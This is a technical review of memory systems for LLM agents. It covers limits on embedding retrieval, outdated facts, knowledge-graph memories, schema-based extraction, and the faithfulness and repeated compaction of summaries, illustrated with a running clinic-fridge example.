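Some questions need several memories at once, and there is a limit on which groups a search can return together. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, derive it for stores in which each text has one embedding. Suppose there are n texts, each embedding has d numbers and length 1, and a search returns the top k. Suppose also that for every possible set of k texts, some query scores all of them above all the others by a margin of at least 2γ. Then

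C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d, and so d ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ),

where C(n, k) is the number of different sets of k texts.

The proof shows that the queries need room. Take two different sets, S and T, with a text i that is only in S and a text j that is only in T. The query for S must score i above j by 2γ, and the query for T must do the reverse. Adding the two conditions gives

(u_S − u_T) · (v_i − v_j) ≥ 4γ,

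where u stands for a query's embedding and v for a text's. Since v_i − v_j has a length of at most 2, the two queries must be at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around the queries therefore don't overlap, and all of them fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ. Dividing the volume of the large ball by that of a small one gives (1 + 1/γ)^d, the largest possible number of queries and therefore of sets.

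With γ = 0.1, each embedding needs at least 425 numbers for a search to be able to return any set of 100 texts out of a million, and at least 3,296 for any set of 1,000. An agent's memory is usually much smaller. For any set of five entries out of 10,000, the formula gives a minimum of only 18 numbers, and common embeddings have over a thousand.

Embeddings need more numbers than the formula gives. Weller and colleagues also optimized embeddings directly, without computing them from text, so that every pair of documents in a small collection could be the top two results for some query. For 100 documents, they needed more than 18 numbers per embedding, while the formula gives 4. Extending their curve suggests that 1,024 numbers could handle every pair among about 4 million documents. That is a long extrapolation from small collections, but a store of a few thousand memories is far below that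 limit.

Real embedding models fail much sooner. Weller and colleagues built a dataset called LIMIT, with 50,000 short profiles of invented people and 1,000 questions such as "Who likes apples?", each with two right answers. Models from 2025, some using 4,096 numbers per embedding, struggled to get even 20% of the right profiles into their top 100. On a version with only 46 profiles, the best model put fewer than 60% of the right profiles in its top two, and none had all of them even in its top 20. Gemini 2.5 Pro read all 46 profiles at once and answered every question correctly.

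Keyword search with BM25 was nearly perfect on LIMIT because the questions repeat words from the profiles. When Weller and colleagues replaced those words with synonyms in the small version, its score fell by about 89%, below the scores of most of the embedding models.

A likely reason the models failed on 46 profiles is that each profile lists many unrelated things, and a single embedding has to match searches for any of them. The theorem doesn't explain the failure, since optimized embeddings with only 12 numbers can solve the 46-profile version. Unfamiliar material isn't the main cause either, because training a model on similar questions hardly helped. A long chunk of conversation also puts many unrelated things into one embedding, which may be part of why Wu and colleagues got better retrieval when they added extracted facts to the keys.

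The theorem doesn't apply to systems that keep several embeddings per text, or to searches that may miss a few items. It also doesn't identify which sets a search can't retrieve. Longer embeddings help, but Killingback and colleagues found that each increase in length helps less than the one before, and that on some tasks unlike the training data, it made results worse.

### Old values and their corrections

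A correction often repeats the old statement with one value changed, so the two have similar embeddings. Changing "port 8000" to "port 8080", for example, is a smaller edit than rephrasing the sentence. Yadav (2026), in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, measured the cosine similarity of 98 pairs of statements. The 22 contradictions averaged 0.812, and the 32 restatements averaged 0.800.

A difference of 0.012 on so few pairs doesn't establish that contradictions are generally closer, and Yadav develops a product that addresses the problem. But the similarity scores clearly overlap, ranging from 0.49 to 1.00 for restatements and from 0.53 to 1.00 for contradictions. No similarity cutoff identified restatements with a precision above 67%. A system that treats very similar statements as duplicates will therefore discard some corrections.

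Exact values cause trouble in retrieval too. Yadav gave a small model ordinary search results and asked it about settings, software versions, function names and interfaces that had changed, without letting it decline to answer. The model gave the old value 15% to 40% of the time across four sets of 20 to 30 cases. Negation might cause similar trouble, since "move the stock" and "do not move the stock" differ by two short words, but Yadav's examples cover changed values, not negation.

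*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested outdated facts on a larger scale, using 468 Wikidata facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team a cyclist rides for. The memory receives each version in order, 995 statements in all, and then a question about the current value. Cosine similarity ranked the current version first for 46.4% of the facts and an outdated one first for 53.0%. It almost always found the right fact, but it did not reliably rank the current version above outdated ones. Facts had 2.13 versions on average, so picking a version at random would do about as well (1/2.13, or 47%). BM25 ranked the current version first for 40.0% of the facts.

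### Sorting by date

The obvious fix is to sort the most similar results from newest to oldest. When Murshed did this with the top two, the current version came first for 92.5% of the facts. For the 45 facts with three or more versions, this fell to 53.3%, because the newest version was often not in the top two. The method also needs correct timestamps. When Murshed shuffled them, the overall figure fell to 48.4%.

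Better ranking didn't always produce better answers. Murshed gave the top five results to two models, Qwen 2.5 14B and GLM-4.6, and measured how often each answered correctly:

| Results given to the model | Qwen, no dates | GLM, no dates | Qwen, years shown | GLM, years shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked by similarity | 55.8% | 61.1% | 95.9% | 95.7% |
| Newest of the top two first | 32.9% | 67.7% | 95.7% | 94.4% |

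Without dates, sorting made Qwen much worse and GLM somewhat better. The prompt still included the old versions and gave no indication that the order mattered. When Murshed reversed the order of the results, sorting raised Qwen's score by 13.9 points instead of lowering it by 22.9, so Qwen was apparently favoring whichever result came last.

Another comparison isolates the effect of leaving old versions in the store. Two set-ups returned the same first result for every question, but only one had removed the old versions. Without dates, Qwen answered 98.3% of the questions correctly with the old versions removed and 32.7% with them present. When Murshed added the year to each statement, Qwen scored 98.3% in both set-ups. If a store has reliable dates, including them in the prompt is therefore a very easy fix, at least for facts as simple as these.

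Some systems record which version of a fact is current but don't use that information when searching. Graphiti, an open-source graph memory, marks a statement as invalid when a later one contradicts it, but its default search returns invalid statements alongside valid ones. On 150 of the facts, it put the current version first 34.7% of the time. When Murshed moved the statements that Graphiti had not marked invalid to the top, the figure rose to 83.3%. The errors this corrected were purely retrieval failures, since the store already contained the answer and recorded that it was current.

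### Removing old versions

Deleting the old version when a new one arrives prevents the contradiction from reaching the model. But the system must first recognize that the two statements are about the same fact. Many vector stores decide this with a similarity cutoff, which reintroduces the problem Yadav measured.

With such a cutoff, the current version came first for 85.9% of the facts in StaleBench when every statement gave the subject's full name. When later statements used a short form, such as "Ebrard" for Marcelo Ebrard, the figure dropped to 51.3%. Matching exact names fell further, from 97.2% to 16.9%.

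The cutoff can leave two versions of a fact as separate entries or merge statements about different facts. A false merge may delete something that is still true. In the clinic, a new reading for fridge B could overwrite the one for fridge A. In a store of about 500 entries, 40 combined statements about different facts when the statements used full names, and 98 did when they used short forms.

A system can mark old statements as invalid instead of deleting them. In Murshed's tests, this made false merges recoverable but roughly doubled the size of the store. When the system was good at recognizing the same fact, marking and deletion gave identical accuracy. With the similarity cutoff, marking was slightly less accurate than deletion (82.1% against 85.9%), because a wrongly invalidated statement ranked below its replacement.

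Asking an LLM which statements are about the same fact is not a reliable remedy either. Murshed gave GLM-4.6 each new statement with the four most similar stored ones and asked which, if any, was about the same fact. The current version then came first for 84.6% of the facts with full names and 45.9% with short forms. GLM-4.6 rarely matched statements about different facts, but it often failed to match statements about the same fact.

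Murshed also rebuilt ERASE, a published method in which a model keeps, rewrites or deletes the five stored facts nearest to each new one. With GLM-4.6 as the model, the current version ranked first in the search results for 95.3% of 150 facts. With the smaller Qwen model, 13.3% of the facts had no version left in the results, because Qwen had deleted facts about people and organizations that the new statement didn't mention.

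Murshed got better results by matching names approximately, both when storing statements and when reading the question. This ranked the current version first for 98.9% of facts with full names and 83.1% of those with short forms. Adding a table of each subject's short forms raised the figures to 99.4% and 91.2%. But both methods started with a list of exactly the subjects that the questions would ask about. With a longer list, the method without the table lost about 20 percentage points of accuracy on short forms. An agent reading open-ended conversation would have to build its own list.

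### Embeddings trained to represent time

Another approach is to teach the search about dates. Hassani, Romero and colleagues (2026), in *TEMPS*, leave an ordinary embedding model unchanged and add a second one that reads a passage together with its date. To create the training data, they convert expressions such as "last summer" into a range of days from a to b, and represent the range by a bell curve with mean (a + b + 1)/2 and variance (b − a + 1)²/12. The target score for two ranges is

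τ = 1 / (1 + KL(p₁ ‖ p₂)),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how poorly the second curve stands in for the first. Unlike cosine similarity, τ depends on the order of the two. A day in the middle of a year scores about 0.16 against that year, while the year scores almost zero against the day. This suits searches in which a text about all of 2020 may answer a question about one day in 2020, but a text about one day says little about the whole year.

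When searching, the system combines the second model's score, τ, with ordinary cosine similarity, as (1 − α) cos + α τ, where α sets the weight given to time. On TimeQA, a set of questions whose answers depend on the date, this raised the mean reciprocal rank of the embedding model E5 from 0.33 to 0.53. The accuracy of a small LLM answering from the search results rose from 29.2% to 38.5%.

The gains were less clear elsewhere. On TS-Retriever, a benchmark with documents that match in topic but not in time, OpenAI's embedding model put a right document first for 30% of questions, and E5 with TEMPS did so for 69%. Most of that gap must come from E5, since adding TEMPS raised E5's mean reciprocal rank only from 0.79 to 0.80. On TempReason, which involves calculating with dates, TEMPS reduced the share of relevant documents in the top five for all four embedding models that Hassani and colleagues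 tried. A rule-based program for reading dates did better.

TEMPS also gives unreliable scores for texts without an expression of time, such as the message "fridge A is at 4 °C", because Hassani and colleagues trained it only on texts that contain one. If the memory system saved a timestamp with the message, it can sort by that timestamp or show it to the model without using an embedding.

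## What do knowledge graphs keep and drop?

A vector store can miss a correction that is worded differently from the question. With a knowledge graph, the system can look for the correction by finding fridge A by name and following the edges, or labelled links, that start there. Building the graph takes several steps, and each can lose information.

### Building the graph

In *Zep*, Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues (2025) published many of the prompts behind Graphiti, the open-source engine that Murshed tested. They all work for Zep, the company that sells Graphiti as a service.

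Graphiti first has an LLM read a new message along with the four before it and list the entities (people, things and concepts) that the new message mentions. Anything missing from the list gets no edges, because a later prompt limits relations to "facts only between the provided entities". KGGen, another extractor, also lists entities first, and *SocraticKG* (2026) found that KGGen omits facts when this step fails. Extracting triples directly kept more facts but left the graph more fragmented. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) likewise traces many errors in graph memories to entity extraction rather than search.

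The next step merges different names for the same thing. Graphiti finds similar names by embedding and keyword, and an LLM decides whether they match. A missed match leaves two entries for fridge A, each with part of its history, while a false match mixes two fridges together, as happened with facts in StaleBench. *KGGen* (Mo, Yu and colleagues, 2025) converts all names to lowercase and groups words with similar meanings, such as "vulnerabilities", "vulnerable" and "weaknesses". It groups relations similarly and ignores differences of tense, so it could treat "is at" and "was at" as one relation.

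*AutoOntic* (Chepurova, Bulatov and colleagues, 2026) sorts entities into types to prevent false merges. The system keeps Paris the city separate from Paris the person, and "documentary film" separate from "film".

An LLM then extracts relations. In Graphiti, each one joins two different entities and has a short label, such as WORKS_FOR, and a sentence with the details. If the LLM didn't list "4 °C" as an entity, the graph can't have an edge from fridge A to its temperature, although the number might survive in a summary of fridge A. AutoOntic may merge "directed" with "was directed by", and must then swap the two entities in one of those relations to avoid reversing who did what.

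Graphiti invalidates old edges that new ones contradict, then groups closely connected entities and has an LLM summarize each group. Because new entities join whichever group most of their neighbors belong to, the groups slowly drift from what a full recalculation would give. Rasmussen and colleagues therefore recommend refreshing them periodically.

### The fridge as triples and as edges

Plain triples might reduce the clinic's March records to this:

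- (fridge A, temperature, 4 °C)
- (fridge A, temperature, 9 °C)
- (stock, location, fridge B)
- (sensor, condition, faulty)
- (manager, prohibited, moving stock back)

The triples contain two conflicting temperatures and no reason to prefer either. They omit the nurse's doubt and the words "until told" from the manager's order, and they don't connect the fault to the 9 °C reading.

The reason for the move is missing too. A triple can link only two things, but the move involved the agent, the stock, two fridges and a sensor reading. A graph can record all of these by making the move an entity, with edges such as (move 1, from, fridge A) and (move 1, reason, reading 1). Graphiti's published prompt rules out entities for actions, but Graphiti can extract the same fact several times, between different pairs of entities.

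Edges with dates and sources keep more. On 1 April, a correct set would look like this, with a blank meaning "still true":

| Edge | True from | True until | Recorded | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (fridge A, temperature, 4 °C) | 2 March | | 2 March, confirmed 9 March | nurse, then technician |
| (fridge A, temperature, 9 °C) | never | never | 5 March, withdrawn 9 March | sensor |
| (stock, location, fridge B) | 5 March | | 5 March | agent's own action |
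| (sensor, condition, faulty) | 5 March or earlier | | 9 March | technician |
| (manager, prohibited, moving stock back) | 9 March | | 9 March | manager |

The agent can now see that the fridge was at 4 °C on 5 March, and that the move was reasonable at the time because the agent's memory held a reading of 9 °C that day. It can also trust the technician over the sensor.

The nurse's doubt and the reason for the move are still missing. The blank end date keeps the manager's order in force, but it doesn't show that someone has to lift it. These properties need extra fields or more text. AutoOntic lets a triple carry qualifiers for time, place or condition. Graphiti stores a sentence on each edge, and according to *MEME* (2026), a memory benchmark, Graphiti's extraction prompt asks for a close paraphrase of the source. An edge could therefore include "The nurse thinks fridge A is at 4 °C but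 hasn't checked", but it would then be the same as an extracted fact, except that it is indexed under two entities.

Graphiti's update rule, as published, would also handle the second row badly. It sets the old edge's end date to the new edge's start date. This works when facts change, such as when someone changes jobs, but the 9 °C reading was never true. If the LLM dated the technician's statement 9 March, the graph would show the fridge at 9 °C from 5 to 9 March. If it dated the statement 2 March, the 9 °C edge would have an end date earlier than its start date.

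### Zep's results

Graphiti puts four dates on each edge: when the fact became true, when it stopped being true, when the system recorded it, and when the system stopped treating it as true. It also keeps the original messages, called episodes, and links them to the entities and facts extracted from them. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that a simple graph of facts does not by itself separate evidence from what an LLM extracted from it. With Graphiti's links, an agent can go back to the nurse's message and find the doubt. Zep warns in its *Context Graph overview* that such a link identifies the source but doesn't guarantee that the source or the extracted fact is correct.

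Zep's 11-point lead over the full history on LongMemEval-S, mentioned earlier, comes from Rasmussen and colleagues. With Zep, GPT-4o read about 1,600 tokens per question instead of 115,000, and the median response time fell from 28.9 seconds to 2.6. Accuracy rose from 45.1% to 62.4% on questions about time and from 44.3% to 57.9% on questions that combine sessions, but it fell from 94.6% to 80.4% on questions about what the assistant had said. GPT-4o could answer most of those when it had the original words, so the graph either lost the information or didn't return it. The test didn't measure how much the links to the original messages help, because Zep returned only facts and entity summaries.

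Other groups have reported weaker results for Zep or Graphiti. On *RUMBA* (2026), a memory benchmark in Russian and English, Graphiti scored 42.7% and 45.1%, while another memory system, Cortex, scored 68.2% and 55.8%. *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (2026) tested Graphiti on 385 difficult cases and found that it lost wording that raw-text stores kept.

Reviewers also disagree about how well Graphiti handles time. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* says it correctly reports where a user lived in February even after the user has moved. *Beyond Dialogue Time* (2026) objects that Zep ignores time when it searches. Murshed's test supports the objection, at least for the default search, which often ranked outdated facts first.

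### Mem0's graph

In *Mem0*, Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025) added a graph to the extracted facts that the system already stored. One LLM call finds entities and another finds relations between them. The system marks outdated relations as invalid instead of deleting them. Entities carry a creation date, but the design has no second timeline like Zep's. When *RUMBA* tested this version, the interface returned no timestamps for graph memories.

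Chhikara and colleagues, who work for Mem0, reported these scores on LoCoMo:

| Questions that need | Number | Mem0 | Mem0 with graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| One piece of information | 841 | 72.9% | 75.7% |
| Several pieces combined | 282 | 67.1% | 65.7% |
| Reasoning about time | 321 | 55.5% | 58.1% |
| General knowledge | 96 | 51.2% | 47.2% |
| All | 1,540 | 66.9% | 68.4% |

The row labels differ from those used by Chhikara and colleagues, which appear to be mixed up. Their category scores are consistent with their overall scores only if "open-domain" means the 841 questions, "single-hop" the 282 and "multi-hop" the 96. Zhu and Wu (2026), in *Agent Zero Memory*, cite the fall in the "multi-hop" score as evidence that adding a graph to extracted facts doesn't work. But on the 282 questions that do combine several facts, the graph lowered the score by only 1.4 points, or about four questions.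 Still, it didn't help link scattered facts, which graphs are supposed to be good at. The overall gain may not come from the graph's structure, since the graph version also gave the answering model about twice as much text (3,616 tokens against 1,764).

Chhikara and colleagues also tested Zep, a competitor, which scored 66.0%. They found that its graph took up more than 600,000 tokens per conversation, compared with about 26,000 for the conversation, because it stored a summary of every entity as well as the facts. Evidently, a graph can lose details even when it is many times larger than the original record.

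Mem0 has since stopped storing labelled relations. According to its documentation page *Graph Memory*, the product now links memories that mention the same entity and uses the links only to rank search results. The graph now serves as an index, and the facts themselves are written as sentences. Mem0 removed graph memory from its open-source version.

### How much of a text does a graph retain?

Mo and colleagues built a benchmark called MINE (Measure of Information in Nodes and Edges) to test how much of a text's information a knowledge graph keeps. An LLM wrote 100 articles of about 1,000 words and listed 15 facts from each, and the researchers checked the facts by hand. An extractor turns each article into a graph. For each fact, the test finds the most similar entities in the graph, collects everything within two links of them, and asks an LLM whether the fact follows from that material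 alone. KGGen retained 66% of the facts, GraphRAG 48%, and OpenIE, a program from 2015, 30%.

Scores have risen since. *Wikontic* (2025) reported 84% to 86%, and Chepurova and colleagues reported 86% to 88% for AutoOntic in November 2026. But KGGen itself scored 82% in their comparison, so much of the progress probably comes from stronger models or updates to KGGen rather than better ways of organizing a graph. Even at 88%, a graph fails on 12% of facts, because the extractor dropped them or the search didn't reach them.

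The test can also be too lenient. The judge accepted the fact that decentralization gives users of cryptocurrencies more control over their funds, based on triples that included (cryptocurrencies, are, decentralized) and (cryptocurrencies, provide control over, funds). Neither triple records that decentralization causes the control. Mo and colleagues print only a sample of the triples, so another may have supplied the link, but they present this example as a success. In the clinic, the same leniency would credit a graph with keeping the reason for the move when it held only the reading and the move.

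Newer tests are stricter. *Traceable Context-Enriched Knowledge Graph Generation with Induced Schemas* (2026) uses MINE with a judge that is not allowed to infer missing edges, and *KGCQual* (Misra, Udandarao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that also checks whether a graph keeps negations. MINE's articles cover general subjects, such as how music affects mood, so a high score is weak evidence that a graph will keep the doubts and instructions in an agent's records.

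*Are Large Language Models Effective Knowledge Graph Constructors?* (2025) measured the loss by taking away the source text, using general-knowledge questions from the WikiQA dataset. When the graph was used without the text passages, accuracy fell from 82.2% to 60.7% for KGGen and from 83.9% to 70.7% for the paper's own method. *A2RAG* (2026) instead deleted random entities from a graph and left the text alone. Searching only the graph then worked much worse, but a system that followed the remaining entities back to their source passages did better than either graph search or text search alone.

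### Graph search and text search

Graphs have generally done worse than verbatim text on questions about conversations, as GraphRAG did in An's experiment. *Selective Forgetting* (2026) compared a graph memory with a simple search over raw text on LongMemEval, using the same answering model for both. On questions about what the assistant had said, raw text scored 91.1% and the graph scored 60.7%. Zep also did worse than the full history on this type of question. Assistants often give long, detailed answers, and an extractor may turn few of the details into edges. The gap was much smaller on questions that combine several sessions, where raw text scored 43.6% and the graph scored 39.8%.

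Graphs are much better than text search for questions about how things connect or whether a list is complete. *Ontology-Grounded Project Memory for Coding Agents* (2026) compared a coding agent's use of a project graph with keyword search over the same content as plain text. It measured F1, which combines the share of the correct items that an answer includes with the share of its items that are correct. On questions about completeness, absence and chains of links, the graph scored 0.94 and the text search 0.25. On a public project, the scores were 0.90 and 0.34. The two tied on ordinary lookups. Because the content was the same, the advantage must come from the graph's structure and the searches it allows. For example, if someone asks the clinic's agent which fridges have had no sensor check this year, a text search has nothing to match because people don't write messages about missed checks.

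A graph also makes updates easier. If the system stores each value under a key such as (fridge A, temperature), it can find the old value without relying on a similarity cutoff. This only works if the system correctly merges different names for the same thing, such as "the left-hand fridge" and "fridge A".

### Fixing the schema in advance

Petrov and colleagues' system, xmemory, relies heavily on keys. Before any messages arrive, someone defines the types of object to remember, their fields and the permitted values. An LLM then determines whether a message describes such an object, which fields it mentions and their values. The system checks each stage and retries only the parts that fail. Exact values stay in their own fields, so no later summary rewrites them, and the system answers questions by querying a database.

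A schema can also distinguish "no" from "unknown". If the fridge records had a field for whether someone had read the thermometer, the nurse's message would set it to "no", while a message that didn't mention the thermometer would leave it "unknown". When a text search finds nothing about the thermometer, the agent can't tell whether the information is missing or the search failed. Petrov and colleagues also instruct the model to leave a field such as the expiry date empty, instead of guessing, when a message doesn't give it.

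They argue that extraction should proceed in small steps because errors add up. If qᵢ is the chance of getting field i right when all earlier fields are right, then

P(whole record correct) = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₘ.

If each of a record's 20 fields has a 97% chance of being correct, the whole record is correct only 54% of the time. Retrying every field that fails a check raises this to (1 − 0.03²)²⁰, or about 98%, if the checks catch every error and the second attempt is independent of the first. But a check of formats and ranges would miss an error such as 4 °C where the correct value is 9 °C.

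In their own test on a set of insurance claims, xmemory with an LLM judge extracted every value correctly for only 62.7% of the claims, far below 98%. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 61.7% in a single pass, a difference well within the variation between runs. Without the judge, xmemory got 50.0%. Extraction was much more reliable for single fields, with an F1 of 97.5% for xmemory with the judge and 97.2% for Gemini.

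The advantage was clearer in a test of the whole memory. Petrov and colleagues wrote facts about employees, patients, students and bank clients into several systems, then changed the facts, for example by having a company change its name and later dissolve. They asked questions after each change. The F1 scores were 97.1% for xmemory, 87.2% for Mem0 without its graph, 86.1% for Mem0 with it, and 80.2% for Zep. On questions about the current state, xmemory made 6 errors and Mem0 without its graph made 29. In another test, on working out who owed what after shared lunches, xmemory scored 95.2% and the other memory products scored between 25.7% and 73.8%. Consumer chat apps from major AI companies reached about 92%, though.

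Petrov and colleagues designed both tests around fixed kinds of record and acknowledge that the results don't cover open-ended conversation. They also didn't include a plain search over verbatim text, so it's unclear how much of the gap comes from the schema and how much from weaknesses in the other products.

Neither test measured what happens to facts that have no field. The design deliberately allows heavy compression of everything outside the schema. If the clinic's schema covered only fridges, temperatures and stock locations, the memory could keep "4 °C" exactly and still lose the manager's order. Petrov and colleagues suggest adding fields when users ask questions that the memory can't answer, filling them from old data where possible and marking the rest as unknown. If the clinic added a field for standing orders in April but hadn't kept the March messages, that field would read "unknown",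 even though the manager had given an order.

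## How faithful are summaries, and what happens when they are summarized again?

A schema restricts a memory to the fields that someone chose. When an LLM writes a summary instead, it can keep anything it likes, but it can also go wrong in more ways. Suppose the agent's record reads, "On 5 March the sensor in fridge A read 9 °C, so I moved the stock to fridge B." A summary could contain any of these errors:

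| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Contradiction of the source | The sensor in fridge B read 9 °C. |
| Unsupported addition | The agent moved the stock and told the manager. |
| Omission | The agent moved the stock to fridge B. |
| Overgeneralization | Fridge A runs too warm. |

The first two categories come from a 2020 study of one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles, in which Maynez and colleagues called them intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations. A summary is faithful if the source supports everything in it. By that definition, an overgeneralization is also unfaithful, but it is harder to spot because it often comes from leaving words out. For example, the record becomes "Fridge A runs too warm" when the summary omits the date and the fact that there was only one reading.

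Some researchers treat an unsupported addition to a summary as harmless if it is true or follows from common sense. That is reasonable for a news summary but riskier in an agent's memory, because an agent that reads the summary a month later can't tell which parts came from the original record.

### How often summaries contain errors

Error rates vary a great deal with the task. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 made no false or distorted statements in 75 long answers about papers on cancer-causing microbes. An earlier test of news summaries, cited in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025), found misrepresentations in 15% of those from GPT models, 17% from Perplexity, 27% from Copilot and 34% from Gemini.

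These rates are hard to measure. The company Vectara has ranked models by the faithfulness of their summaries since 2023, and its paper *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reports that both specialized detectors and LLM judges still have trouble identifying unsupported statements. (RAG, retrieval-augmented generation, means having a model answer from retrieved text.) Vectara has since built a harder test to challenge the strongest models and keeps the dataset private.

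Peters and Chin-Yee studied overgeneralization specifically. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten LLMs, covering 200 abstracts from science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles. They then checked whether each text's conclusions were restricted or generalized. A conclusion counted as generalized if it did any of the following:

- It described a whole category without a quantity, as in "parental warmth is protective".
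- It reported a result in the present tense instead of the past.
- It recommended an action.

At the clinic, these changes could turn "the sensor read 9 °C on 5 March" into "fridge A is at 9 °C", then "fridge A runs too warm", and finally "don't use fridge A".

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a generalized conclusion. The summaries contained them more often, and for most models the problem got worse when the prompt told the model not to introduce inaccuracies:

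| Model | Generalized conclusions, plain request | Generalized conclusions, told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

One of LLaMA's summaries described the drug dulaglutide as "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with type 2 diabetes. The abstract reported only that two specific weekly doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks. The summary dropped the doses, the comparison and the time limit, and it added a claim about safety.

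For the 100 full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee compared LLM summaries with ones that specialists had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a medical digest. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the LLM summaries. The specialists' summaries didn't differ significantly from the articles on this measure.

These figures probably overstate the harm, because the measure is sensitive to tense. In Peters and Chin-Yee's breakdown of errors for the four older models, the number of overgeneralized summaries in every condition equals the number that changed past tense to present. Many readers would accept writing that coffee "does not" increase irregular heartbeats when the source has "did not". In an agent's memory, however, the same small change turns a reading taken on one day into a lasting fact. The models are also old, with the newest dating from early 2025. The Claude models'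 summaries didn't differ significantly from the original abstracts, so overgeneralization is not inevitable.

The model that reads a memory may not correct for overgeneralization. *Generics in science communication* (2026) suggests that LLMs may be less skeptical than people of broad, unquantified claims. If so, one LLM could write "fridge A runs too warm" and another could accept it without question.

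### Faithful summaries that omit what matters

Faithfulness is a kind of precision. It can be written as

faithfulness = (supported statements in the summary) / (all statements in the summary).

Omissions don't appear in this formula. To detect them, a test has to start from the source:

coverage = (needed statements that the summary retains) / (all needed statements in the source).

Deleting a doubtful sentence from a summary can raise its faithfulness score and lower its coverage score. A one-sentence summary that gives only the stock's current location is perfectly faithful, but it has zero coverage for an agent that needs to know about the manager's order. Coverage is also harder to measure, because someone has to decide which statements are needed.

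On the cancer papers, Gemini 2.5 Pro made no false statements but had 68 omissions, the most of any model tested. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash had the fewest omissions but made some false statements. Ranking the models by faithfulness alone would therefore put the one with the most omissions at the top.

Kyrkewood (2026), in *The Sleeping Agent*, traced one type of omission to the summarization prompt. The experiment compressed the ten LoCoMo conversations from about 16,000 tokens to 4,000. The system kept the most important sessions word for word, discarded the least important, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 summarize the rest in three to five sentences each. The prompt asked for facts about the speakers, causes, decisions and their reasons, and open plans, but didn't mention dates.

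Only 3% of dates and other expressions of time survived word for word in the summaries. In one example, a speaker called Caroline says that she went to a support group on 7 May and spoke for about ten minutes. The summary correctly records that she attended and shared her experience, but it leaves out the date.

Kyrkewood then added one sentence to the prompt, requiring the model to preserve all time expressions verbatim. The share preserved rose to 62%, and accuracy on questions about time rose from 15.6% to 47.0%. Accuracy on other types of question didn't fall, and the prompts for answering grew by only about 3%. On the two conversations that Kyrkewood also tested in full, accuracy on these questions was 74.5%, so the added sentence recovered much of the loss but probably not all of it.

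Kyrkewood concludes that ordinary summaries lose times selectively. The survival rates are weak evidence for this because they don't count paraphrases, and only 8% of names and 5% of event descriptions survived word for word. The question scores are more convincing. With the original prompt, the system answered 45.9% of questions about single facts and 40.7% of questions that combine facts, but only 15.6% of questions about time.

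The fix works because Kyrkewood knew what the benchmark would ask about. A developer could add similar sentences for quantities, sources or prohibitions, but each would take up some of the same limited space.

### Summaries of summaries

A model rewrites a rolling summary many times. If each rewrite keeps a detail with probability r, and the rewrites are independent, the detail survives n of them with probability rⁿ. If r is 95%, the detail has a 36% chance of surviving 20 rewrites. Real rewrites aren't independent, because a model that treated a detail as important once will probably do so again.

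Repeated summarization also weakens faithfulness checks. The model that writes the tenth summary receives only the ninth summary and some new messages, so its summary can be completely faithful to that input and still repeat an error from the second. Catching the error would require comparing the summary with the original record, which the system may have deleted.

Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, tested three successive rounds of compaction. They placed 20 project requirements in an 88-turn conversation, each mentioned once in passing, such as a limit of 7 retries instead of the usual 3. They summarized the conversation, added more work, summarized the result, and repeated the process. The averages over five runs were:

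| Rounds of compaction | Total compression | Requirements fully retained | Requirements lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9-fold | 91% | 0% |
| 2 | 17-fold | 62% | 37% |
| 3 | 31-fold | 46% | 53% |

The first round shortened the text ninefold and lost none of the requirements, although 9% survived only in part. The second round shortened it less than twofold and lost more than a third. Rewriting a summary may be more harmful than writing the first one, but the experiment can't separate the effect of repetition from the effect of having less space. The final text was much shorter relative to the whole conversation, and Zahn and Chana didn't test a single 31-fold compression for comparison. The experiment also used only 20 requirements, so its five runs give limited evidence about how others would fare.

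Their other main test used a single compression. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a list of 2,000 invented facts about drugs, such as how strongly a numbered compound binds to a numbered target, and had it summarize them in about 3,000 characters, a 37-fold reduction. They then asked about 20 of the facts. The model answered 8 correctly (40%), replied that it didn't have the information for the other 12, and gave no wrong answers. With the full list in its context, the model had answered almost every question correctly, so the loss came from the summary.

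The 40% figure is almost certainly too high for all 2,000 facts. Retaining 800 facts in 3,000 characters would leave fewer than four characters for each, about enough for a value such as "47.3" but not for the compound it belongs to. A follow-up test also gave much lower figures. Sonnet 4.5 answered 25% of questions after twofold compression and none after fivefold. Claude Opus answered 80% after twofold compression, 45% after fivefold, 15% after tenfold and 5% after twentyfold. Zahn and Chana, who propose a database of exact facts as an alternative to summaries, don't explain the discrepancy.

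Lists of unrelated numbers are among the hardest material to summarize because they have almost no gist. It is mildly reassuring that the model recognized that the information was missing, but it could do so because the questions asked for specific values. If a summary drops a requirement, a later task may not prompt the agent to look for it.

### Lessons rewritten after every problem

Some agents store lessons from past tasks as well as facts about them. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested whether repeated consolidation damages these lessons. They used puzzles in the style of the ARC-AGI benchmark, where the solver works out a rule from a few examples of colored grids and applies it to a new grid.

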